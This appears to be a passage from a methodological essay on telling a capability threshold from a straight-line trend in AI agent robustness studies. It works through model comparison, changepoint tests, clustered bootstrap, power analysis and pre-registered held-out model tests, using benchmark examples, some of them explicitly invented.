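AIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the residual sum of squares (the squared errors added up), and k is the number of constants estimated from the data, including the size of the scatter. Lower values are better, and a difference of less than about 2 is usually too small to matter.

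The ten models that Xu and colleagues tested on Toolathlon are a good worked example because their relative loss falls steeply as the clean score rises.

| Model | Clean score | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12% | 40.8% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 16% | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24% | 22.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% | 24.7% |
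| Kimi-K3 | 32% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34% | 12.6% |

A straight line would produce a significant difference between weaker and stronger models at several cutoffs, so finding one doesn't establish a threshold. By eye, there seems to be a step between 16 and 24. The three models below it lost 48.2 percent on average and the seven above it lost 22.1 percent (t = 5.1). But cutting at 26 or 30 also gives a significant difference (t = 2.9 and t = 2.3), and the three cutoffs can't all be the threshold.

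The best straight line is

relative loss = 68.6 − 1.55 × clean score

The next table compares it with the other shapes. Since loss falls with capability, the hinge is flat at first and then slopes downward.

| Shape | Constants (k) | RSS | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 2 | 1,879 | 56.4 | 57.0 |
| Straight line | 3 | 512 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Step between 16 and 24 | 4 | 447 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
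| Hinge, flat up to 16 | 4 | 414 | 45.2 | 46.4 |
| S-curve | 5 | 381 | 46.4 | 47.9 |

All four falling shapes are far better than no relation, and they are almost indistinguishable from one another. The hinge has the lowest AIC and the line has the lowest BIC, both by less than 0.2.

The result also depends on how estimated constants are counted and penalized. The location of the step is one of these constants, and forgetting to count it would give the step an AIC of 44.0 and wrongly suggest a threshold. A common correction for small samples adds 2k(k + 1) ÷ (n − k − 1) to the AIC, which puts the line at 49.4, ahead of the hinge at 53.2 and the step at 54.0. That is a reasonable argument for using the line as a working description, but the line's lead mostly reflects how heavily the correction penalizes an extra constant when there are only ten data points.

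Another check is to leave out one model at a time, fit the shape to the other nine and predict the missing one. The break has to be searched for again each time, or the left-out model will have influenced where it falls. The root-mean-square error is 9.5 points for the line, 8.4 for the step and 15.2 for no relation, so the step predicts slightly better than the line. The hinge can't be scored fairly, because Qwen3.8-Max is the only model below 16. Without it, any bend at or below 16 fits the remaining nine equally well, and each gives a different prediction for Qwen3.8-Max.

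These data are not enough to distinguish a line from a threshold. They are also noisier than the calculation assumes, since the difference between a clean score of 16 percent and one of 24 percent is only two solved tasks.

### Allowing for the search

A significance test for a threshold must account for having searched for the break and use the right null hypothesis, and both are easy to get wrong.

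The allowance is necessary because a search has many chances to find a large difference. The usual tables of critical values don't apply because the jump's location has no meaning if there is no jump. *Testing for a General Changepoint in Medical and Psychometric Studies* (D'Angelo, 2025) gives critical values for the largest t over all possible breaks. With ten observations, the largest t must exceed 3.66 to be significant at the 5 percent level, compared with about 2.3 for a break fixed beforehand. A related test from Andrews uses likelihood ratios and searches for breaks only in roughly the middle 70 percent of the observations. Its critical value is 8.85, compared with 3.84 for a known break.

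Davies' test does the same for a change in slope. For example, *Early African Swine Fever Dynamics in Wild Boar After Reemergence in Catalonia* uses it to check whether the front of an outbreak changed speed at an unknown date.

However, the ten hypothetical models on a perfect line have a t of 5, which is well above 3.66. The test correctly allows for the search and still finds a "break", because it compares a step with no relation at all. Someone who wants to know whether there is a threshold or a line has to make the line the null hypothesis. Fong and colleagues give a general form that allows this, with a straight line plus a jump and a change of slope at t. Leaving out the change of slope gives

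relative loss = a + b × clean score + j × (1 if the clean score is above t, otherwise 0)

The null hypothesis is that j is zero. On Toolathlon, with a break at 20, the estimate is a drop of 16.5 points with a standard error of 11.7, so p is about 0.20 even before correcting for the search. The 95 percent interval runs from a drop of 44 points to a rise of 11, which includes both no jump and the full 26-point step.

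A break between 12 and 16 improves the fit slightly more, but losses are larger above the break than below it, the opposite of what a rise in robustness predicts. The break also depends entirely on Qwen3.8-Max, which solved three clean tasks. Andrews' restriction of breaks to the middle of the range would rule it out.

Fong and colleagues calculate the improvement in fit at every candidate break and take the largest. They then simulate how large that maximum would be if there were no threshold, which gives a p-value that accounts for the search over breaks.

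Locating a threshold is a separate problem from detecting one. Hansen (2000) provides the standard way to put a confidence interval around the location of a jump. *Robust Inference for Threshold Regression Models* (Hidalgo, Lee and Seo, 2017) extends this to cases where the analyst doesn't know whether the relation jumps or only bends. If the analyst allows for a jump but the relation only bends, the error in the estimated location shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many observations.

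Even when the right type of bend is chosen, its location is hard to estimate. In one example, Fong and colleagues used data from 236 mothers with HIV to estimate the level of antibody activity above which transmission to the child became less likely. The estimate was 7.4 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95 percent interval from 5.5 to 8.2, and every study of agents has far fewer than 236 models.

Even a large dataset may not clearly show whether a relationship is bent or straight. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* tests whether intelligence matters less for creativity above some level, using a search-corrected test and BIC. The slope falls from 0.103 to about 0.028 at an intelligence score of 102. The test's p-value is 0.010, but its 99 simulated samples couldn't have given a much lower one. The bent line's BIC is 33,634.06, only 2.2 lower than the straight line's 33,636.25.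 This is modest evidence for a bend.

### Cells from the same model are not independent

Zhang and Guo's 68 cells come from only ten models. If one model is unusually sensitive to paraphrases, it will probably be so on both arithmetic and multi-document questions, and under both scaffolds, so its six cells repeat much of the same information.

The size of the problem depends on how similar cells from one model are. If capability is a general index, so that all of a model's cells have the same value on the horizontal axis, a standard approximation is

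effective number of cells = number of cells ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cells per model and ρ is the correlation between cells from the same model, after allowing for capability. With ten models, six cells each and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 cells carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Running each model on a hundred benchmarks would raise that only to about 20. More tasks and runs make each model's result more precise, but they can't show how much the next model will differ from these ten.

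Having few models is less of a problem when capability is measured as accuracy on the task, because each model's accuracy varies between benchmarks. A strong model on a hard benchmark can have the same accuracy as a weak model on an easy one. But differences between benchmarks also affect the trend, as they did in the single-question results of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

Models from the same developer may not be independent either, since they often share training data and methods. The ten models on Toolathlon come from seven providers, with two each from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Leaving out one provider at a time, instead of one model at a time, reverses the earlier result.

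| Typical miss, in points of relative loss | Line | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out one model at a time | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Leaving out one provider at a time | 9.1 | 11.1 |

Most of the change comes from the GLM models. Without GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, the best break is between 24 and 28 instead of between 16 and 24. The step then predicts a loss of 40.2 percent for both GLM models, but GLM-5.2 lost 55.6 percent and GLM-5.1 lost 22.1 percent. Because the threshold moves when one provider is left out, it is not much use to a buyer considering a new provider.

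### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result could vary by chance, using artificial datasets made from the real one. The wild cluster version keeps each model's cells together. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) describes the main difference from the ordinary wild bootstrap, which is that it draws one random number per cluster instead of one per observation. To test for a threshold against a line, an analyst could use it as follows:

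1. Fit the straight line to all cells and note how far each cell is above or below it.
2. Toss a coin for each model. On heads, leave that model's deviations as they are. On tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add the deviations back to the line. This gives an artificial dataset in which the relation is a line but each model's cells still deviate together.
4. Search for the best step in the artificial dataset, exactly as in the real one, and record how much it improves on the line.
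5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which the improvement is at least as large as in the real data.

This accounts for both the search and the clustering. If models from one provider tend to deviate together, the analyst can toss the coins by provider instead of by model.

The method works poorly with very few clusters, though. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) points out that G clusters allow only 2^G combinations of signs. Ten models allow 1,024, so most of the 10,000 draws that Zhang and Guo used must be repeats. Seven providers allow 128 combinations but only 64 distinct results, because reversing every sign gives the same improvement in fit. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.016. With five providers it would be 0.06, so even a clear pattern could not be significant at the 5 percent level.

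*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) recommends drawing from six possible values instead of two when there are fewer than about 12 clusters. With seven providers, this gives 279,936 possible combinations, which removes the coarse steps in the p-value but adds no information about providers outside those seven.

The clusters also need to be fairly similar. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), the only analysis of the method with a small, fixed number of clusters requires rather restrictive conditions on how alike they are. Models that range from one billion parameters to the largest commercial systems may not meet these conditions. The method also works poorly when one side of a comparison has very few clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* explains that it then usually finds too few significant results.

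Zhang and Guo report that their regression coefficients are not significant under this bootstrap, whether the clusters are the ten models or the seven families. They are right not to claim more, but with so few clusters, the test could easily miss a real effect.

### Mixed models

A mixed model describes the dependence between cells instead of simulating it:

consistency = shape(capability) + model effect + benchmark effect + noise

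The shape can be a line, a step or any of the others. The model effect is how much more or less steady a model is, across all its cells, than expected from its capability. The analyst treats these effects as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The more the models differ in this way, the more uncertain the shape is.

This makes good use of uneven data, such as models that ran on only some of the benchmarks, and it shows how much of the scatter comes from the models themselves. But it has to estimate the width of the bell curve from very few draws. Even if the effects of seven providers were known exactly, the true width could be anywhere from about two-thirds of the estimate to more than double. With three benchmarks the estimate would be almost worthless, so it's better to give each benchmark its own fixed constant.

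If capability is a general index, a simpler option is to average each model's cells and analyze the resulting ten points. This loses little when every model ran on the same benchmarks, and it makes clear that the analysis rests on ten points rather than 68.

### How many models would be enough

The number of models needed depends on how large the jump is compared with the scatter between models of equal capability. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80 percent chance of a significant result at the 5 percent level, assuming the models are spread evenly over the range of capability and the true relation is a step in the middle.

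| Jump ÷ scatter | Step against no relation, break known | Step against a line, break known | Step against a line, break searched for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 130 | 260 |
| 2 | 11 | 34 | 65 |
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 30 |

Distinguishing a step from a line takes roughly two and a half to four times as many models as distinguishing a step from no relation, because a line fits a step quite well. When models are evenly spread in capability, a straight line accounts for three-quarters of the variance between the low and high groups, so only the remaining quarter can be used to distinguish the two shapes.

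Searching for the break nearly doubles the number of models needed again. The estimates in the last column are rough because they use D'Angelo's critical values, which are for a test against no relation. They are probably also somewhat too high. By the same method, telling a step from no relation would take about 65 models when the jump is as large as the scatter, but in D'Angelo's simulations a standard search-corrected test already had 77 percent power with 50.

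A bend is harder to detect than a jump. For the same total rise, distinguishing a bend at a known point in the middle of the range from a straight line takes about three times as many models as distinguishing a jump from one. D'Angelo also finds that a bend is easiest to detect near the middle of the range.

On Toolathlon, the scatter around the fitted shapes is between seven and eight points. For a 26-point jump, about 14 evenly spread models would be enough to tell a threshold from a line if the location of the break were known, and about 23 if it had to be searched for. But a search tends to pick the break where chance has exaggerated the jump, so the true jump may be smaller. With the 16.5-point estimate from the test against a line, the numbers rise to about 28 and 55. Xu and colleagues have data on only ten models, several of which share a provider.

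### Why models near the threshold are the most informative

Those numbers apply when testers can't choose which models to run. Choosing models carefully can reduce them considerably, because the line and the step differ much more at some capability levels than at others.

Suppose consistency jumps from 0 to 1 in the middle of the capability range. The best straight line through evenly spread models runs from −0.25 to 1.25, so it misses the step by 0.25 at each end. The line and the step agree one-sixth of the way in from either end, so a model there doesn't help distinguish them. Just below and just above the threshold, the line predicts 0.5 while the step predicts 0 and 1, so the gap between them is twice as large as at the ends.

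If all the models were just below or just above the suspected threshold, a straight line would predict almost no difference between the two groups. Comparing their averages would then be a fair test, and it would need only the number of models in the table's "no relation" column, which is 11 instead of 34 for a jump of twice the scatter. A few models further away would still help the tester estimate the line's slope and check whether the threshold is in the wrong place.

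Telling a threshold from a line on Toolathlon means finding models with clean scores between 16 and 24 percent, where there are currently none. For two models at 18 and 22 percent, the line predicts losses of 41 and 35 percent, a gap of six points. A threshold at 20 percent predicts losses of 48 and 22 percent, a gap of 26 points. One pair wouldn't be enough to tell which is right, because a scatter of about eight points per model makes the difference between two models vary by about 11 points. The average difference over four pairs would vary by less than six points, which is small enough to tell the two predictions apart.

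Testers need to measure capability most precisely for models near the threshold, because these are easy to put on the wrong side of it. Suppose the threshold is at 60 and two groups of models measure 58 and 62, with a standard error of five points. About a third of the models in each group will actually belong in the other, and the measured jump in robustness will shrink to roughly 30 percent of its true size. Reducing the share of misplaced models to 5 percent requires a standard error of about 1.2 points, which takes around 1,600 questions per model.

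## Designing a test with held-out models and a partition fixed in advance

Someone who finds a threshold in one set of models has to test it on held-out models. Zhang and Guo tried this with one extra model, which can't show where behaviour changes because it belongs to only one capability tier. About eight new models could be enough if the tester chooses them for their capability and writes down beforehand what the threshold and the straight line each predict.

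### What to settle before the first run

Suppose the claim is that, on a certain kind of task, agents with at least 60 percent accuracy change their answers much less than agents below 60 percent when the prompt is paraphrased. The numbers in the following plan are only examples, but a registration needs specific numbers because a word like "strong" would let researchers move the boundary later.

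1. Define capability and name its source. Here it is accuracy over 1,600 undisturbed runs that play no part in the robustness score. A tester who prefers a general index should record its version and date.
2. Define the robustness score and its chance baseline. A suitable score is the rate of changed answers after a paraphrase minus the rate after an identical rerun. Report the clean and perturbed success rates beside it.
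3. Fix everything else that affects the agent, including the model version, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort and token budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets a similar rule for comparing single agents with teams of agents, which is that the tester declares which resources are matched before looking at the outcomes.
4. State the threshold as a number, and say on which side a model exactly at the threshold belongs.
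5. Keep the middling models. AgentDiff's partition leaves out mid-tier models on tractable tasks, yet a step and a line disagree most about models near the threshold.
6. List the grounds for exclusion and say how to count failed runs. For example, two people who haven't seen any agent's answers might remove paraphrases that change the solution. A run that crashes because of the provider's servers might get one repeat before it counts as missing.
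7. Fit a line and a step to the old data and write down the constants. Nobody may adjust them afterwards.
8. Choose one main test, its direction and its significance level.
9. Set the smallest jump that matters, such as five points more than the line already predicts. Otherwise a jump of one point could count as a success merely because it goes the right way.
10. Write a rule for choosing the new models. It might require at least one model well below the threshold, five within ten points of it and one well above, with no more than two from any provider. The tester can measure capability first and then select models, as long as nobody has seen their robustness results.
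11. Lodge the plan and the analysis code in a public registry that dates every version, such as the Open Science Framework. Zhang and Guo describe their partition as pre-registered but name no registry where a reader could check the date.

This would be a large test by current standards. If the robustness score uses 1,000 tasks, each run as an original, a repeat and a paraphrase, the test requires 4,600 runs per model, or 36,800 for eight models. Ge and colleagues report that running an average agent on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500. At that price per task, the test would cost about $26,000 to $37,000. Using fewer clean runs for models far from the threshold would reduce the cost.

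### How new a held-out model is

Testers use "held out" for several degrees of novelty, which rule out different explanations for a successful prediction.

| What is new | What a successful prediction rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with the same models | The pattern depended on particular questions | Quirks of those models |
| Pairing of a known model with a known scaffold | The pattern depended on particular pairings | Quirks of those models or scaffolds |
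| Model from a known family | The pattern depended on individual models | Training data and methods that the family shares |
| Model from a new family | The pattern depended on the families already studied | The tester's prior knowledge of the model |
| Model released after registration | The tester chose models already known to fit | Test questions in the training data |

Ge and colleagues held out tasks, individual results, pairings of model and scaffold, and whole benchmarks in separate experiments. Their method estimates each model's ability from its past results, so it can't make predictions for a model that has none. Their success in predicting results for new pairings therefore isn't evidence that a pattern will extend to new models.

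A new model from a known family provides a fairly weak test, because models from the same family may have the same difficulty with paraphrases. Using a model from a new family avoids this problem, but the tester may already have used the model or read about it, and could unintentionally pick models that are likely to fit the claim. Using only models released after the registration date prevents this.

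Later models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training. A model that has memorized a question might answer the original correctly and fail on a paraphrase, which would make it look more sensitive to wording than it is on unfamiliar tasks. The most convincing test would combine newly released models with unpublished questions.

A held-out model can be less independent of the test than it appears if the same model, or a related one, writes the paraphrases or judges the answers. If one Qwen model writes the paraphrases, the familiar wording may make another look steadier than it would with paraphrases written by a person. In AgentDiff, the held-out model had itself written paraphrases for an earlier part of the study. A model that judges the answers could likewise give higher scores to phrasing similar to its own. It would help to use at least two generators from families outside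 the test, and to compare numerical answers with a simple program instead of a model.

### Frozen predictions for eight new models

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the old models gave these two fits, where "changed answers" is the robustness score from the plan, in percentage points:

line: changed answers = 34 − 0.3 × accuracy

step: changed answers = 24 below 60 percent accuracy, and 8 from 60 percent upwards

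The tester registers both, then runs eight new models.

| Accuracy | Line predicts | Step predicts | Observed | Closer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.0 | 24 | 27 | Line |
| 50% | 19.0 | 24 | 23 | Step |
| 54% | 17.8 | 24 | 22 | Step |
| 57% | 16.9 | 24 | 25 | Step |
| 63% | 15.1 | 8 | 14 | Line |
| 68% | 13.6 | 8 | 9 | Step |
| 84% | 8.8 | 8 | 10 | Line |
| 94% | 5.8 | 8 | 5 | Line |

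The step has a root-mean-square error of 2.9 points, against 4.0 for the line, but each shape is closer for four models. This tie is misleading because the line's four include the models at 30, 84 and 94 percent. The two predictions differ by at most 2.2 points for those three models, so a little noise could change which is closer. The plan should therefore count only models for which the predictions differ by at least five points, which are the five in the middle.

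Four of those five models fall closer to the step's prediction. If each model were equally likely to fall closer to either prediction, the probability of at least four of five favoring the step would be 6 in 32, or 19 percent, and the probability of all five doing so would be 1 in 32, or 3.1 percent. A one-sided sign test with five models is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if all five fall closer to the step's prediction. With four models it can't reach that level, since even four of four has a probability of 6.25 percent.

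This is a demanding standard. Even if the step were exactly right, with models scattered around it with a standard deviation of three points, all five models would fall closer to the step only about 43 percent of the time.

A test that uses the size of the misses gets more out of the same models. It measures how far the results moved from the line's predictions towards the step's:

weight = sum of (observed − line) × (step − line) ÷ sum of (step − line)²

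The weight is 0 if the results match the line's predictions and 1 if they match the step's. Here it is 0.66 (132.4 ÷ 202.1), with a 95 percent interval from 0.25 to 1.06, so we can reject the line but not the step. The interval assumes that the models are independent and that their scatter follows a bell curve. An S-curve could also produce a weight between 0 and 1.

The same eight results are inconclusive under the sign test and fairly clear under the weight. The plan has to name one main test, because a tester who chose between them after seeing the results could report the answer they preferred.

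The jump also has to be large enough to matter. Changed answers fall by 11.8 points from the three models just below the threshold to the two just above it. The line predicts a fall of about 3.5 points between those groups, so the extra drop is about eight points, more than the five the plan required.

The tester should report this comparison without the old data, because the old models determined both predictions and their results can outweigh the new ones in a pooled average. If an effect averages 13 points in twelve old cells and 1 point in four new ones, the pooled average is still 10 points, which looks like a confirmation. The tester can report a pooled estimate separately for readers who want the best overall figure.

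### A threshold for teams of agents

Researchers have already tested a threshold claim about a different question in broadly this way. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with teams that divide or discuss a task. They ran 260 configurations of models and team designs on six benchmarks. Adding agents was unlikely to help once a single agent solved more than a certain share of the tasks. This threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 percent of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

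Their longer preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), puts the threshold at about 45 percent. Its validation used two new benchmarks but only one new model. The other eight models in the table of validation results had already appeared in the original experiments, and all nine came from the same three providers. The abstract gives the 45 percent figure for 180 configurations on four other benchmarks, which suggests that the threshold came before the validation. But the regression used to calculate the final threshold includes the validation benchmarks, so they weren't fully held out.

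The 94 percent figure also depends on how "helping" is defined. Kim and colleagues count 16 configurations, but the table lists 18. The rule is right in 17 of those 18, or 94 percent, if a team counts as helping when the best of four team designs beats the single agent. It is right in only 15, or 83 percent, if the average of the four designs is used instead. The count of 17 also treats Gemini 2.5 Pro as above the 45 percent threshold on Terminal-Bench, where it scored exactly 45 percent alone.

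Taking the best of four designs also makes the rule's prediction easy to meet below the threshold. If all five systems were equally good, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent up to 80 percent of the time by luck. With only 20 tasks per benchmark, chance differences in scores can be large. The rule is more convincing above the threshold, where the average team did worse than the single agent in all nine configurations.

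Even if every prediction were correct, that wouldn't show that behaviour changes suddenly at 45 percent. The rule predicts only whether a team helps or hurts, and a gain that declines in a straight line and reaches zero at 45 percent would give the same predictions. Kim and colleagues calculated the threshold as the point where the effect of adding agents changes sign in a linear regression.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a similar crossing point for agents that discuss their answers. Suppose that each round of discussion corrects a wrong answer with one fixed probability and spoils a right answer with another:

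change in accuracy = (1 − p) × chance of correction − p × chance of spoiling

Suppose a round of discussion has a 9 percent chance of correcting a wrong answer and an 11 percent chance of spoiling a right one. Discussion then raises accuracy by four points if accuracy before the round was 25 percent, leaves it unchanged at 45 percent, and lowers it by four points at 65 percent. The change in accuracy follows a straight line, but the decision whether to hold a discussion has a threshold at 45 percent, where the line crosses zero.

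The validation table allows a rough comparison between a straight line and a threshold. Across the 18 configurations, the best-fitting straight line typically misses the average gain from teamwork by 8.8 points, and the best-fitting step at 45 percent misses it by 8.1. The step fits slightly better, but the difference is too small to decide between them, especially since each model appears twice. Kim and colleagues describe their threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems right.

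The preprint also applies the fitted equation to three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on a web research benchmark. All three had a general capability score of 75, above the range of 42 to 71 it was fitted on, so the equation gave the same predictions for each. It predicted that a single agent would solve 52 percent of the tasks, but the three models solved 45, 36 and 34 percent. It also incorrectly predicted which team design would perform best for each model. New models that share one capability score can test the accuracy of such predictions, but not the shape of the relation between capability and performance.

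### A registered hypothesis about scaffolds

Before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered four hypotheses, including that the most capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than mid-tier ones. Changing the scaffold isn't strictly a perturbation, but the hypothesis comes from a similar intuition that capable models depend less on how a task is presented.

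Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA tasks at the two easier levels, with three attempts per task. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a fault in one provider's software.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
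| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

At Level 1, the gap shrinks from Haiku to Opus, as predicted. At Level 2, Opus has the largest gap, even though it is the most capable of the three Claude models. Starace therefore rejected the hypothesis's predicted direction, although scaffold effects did differ between models.

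However, whether the hypothesis is rejected depends on how one reads it. It predicted smaller gaps for Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 than for mid-tier models. The average gap at Level 2 is 17 points for those three and 24 for Haiku and Sonnet, so a registered comparison of averages would have matched the prediction. The registered significance test could show only that scaffold effects differ between models, not that they shrink with capability. The result is good evidence against the claim that every more capable model has a smaller gap, but weaker evidence against the claim that gaps shrink on average.

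The treatment of failed runs also affected the results. If the attempts affected by the software fault count as wrong answers, Opus's gap falls from 28 to 14 points at Level 2 and rises from 3 to 13 at Level 1. Starace sensibly reported the results both ways, since nobody had foreseen the fault.

Starace held out no models. Starace set the hypotheses before collecting any of the data, but the tasks came from GAIA's public validation set, whose answers the models may have seen in training. Starace planned to make a submission to GAIA's hidden test set but did not do so.

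### Objections to registering a test

Models change so quickly that a registered test may be out of date before it is finished. Some also change without notice or disappear. Starace could not pin Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to a fixed version, so nobody can be sure of repeating that part of the experiment. Testers should therefore save the full outputs, not only the scores.

But the objection is stronger against a plan based on particular models than against one based on levels of capability. If the claim is about agents above 60 percent accuracy, each new release can be used to test the same frozen predictions. The supply of models near the threshold could run out as models improve, although smaller models may still score in that range. Harder tasks would bring scores back down to that range, but they would require a new registration because the threshold might be different.

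A dishonest or careless tester can also get around registration by running the experiment first and registering the successful analysis afterwards, or by registering several plans and mentioning only the one that worked. Using models released after the registration date largely prevents the first, unless the tester had early access to them. A public registry makes the second easier to detect, and having another group run the test helps against both.

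Vague plans and later deviations are probably more common than fraud. Starace planned to turn reasoning mode on but left it off because its costs were unpredictable. The plan also called for the same tools in every scaffold, but the ReAct agents had a different set, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of scaffold and tools. Registration didn't prevent this problem, but it let Starace report deviations from a fixed plan, so readers can discount the affected comparisons.

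Registration restricts only the analysis that researchers present as a test, so they can still explore the same data for results they didn't expect. Starace found that the planner-actor-rater scaffold, which divides the work among three roles, clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for all three Claude models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. The registered hypothesis had predicted an advantage at that level without distinguishing between providers. The next registration could include this difference as a hypothesis and test it on new models from each provider.

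Money spent on thousands of registered runs still can't be used to try new tasks or scores. A group with ten models and only a rough idea of where the threshold lies would probably learn more by exploring further. In that case, it should present the threshold as a hypothesis and wait to freeze its predictions until it can say where it expects the jump and how large it should be.
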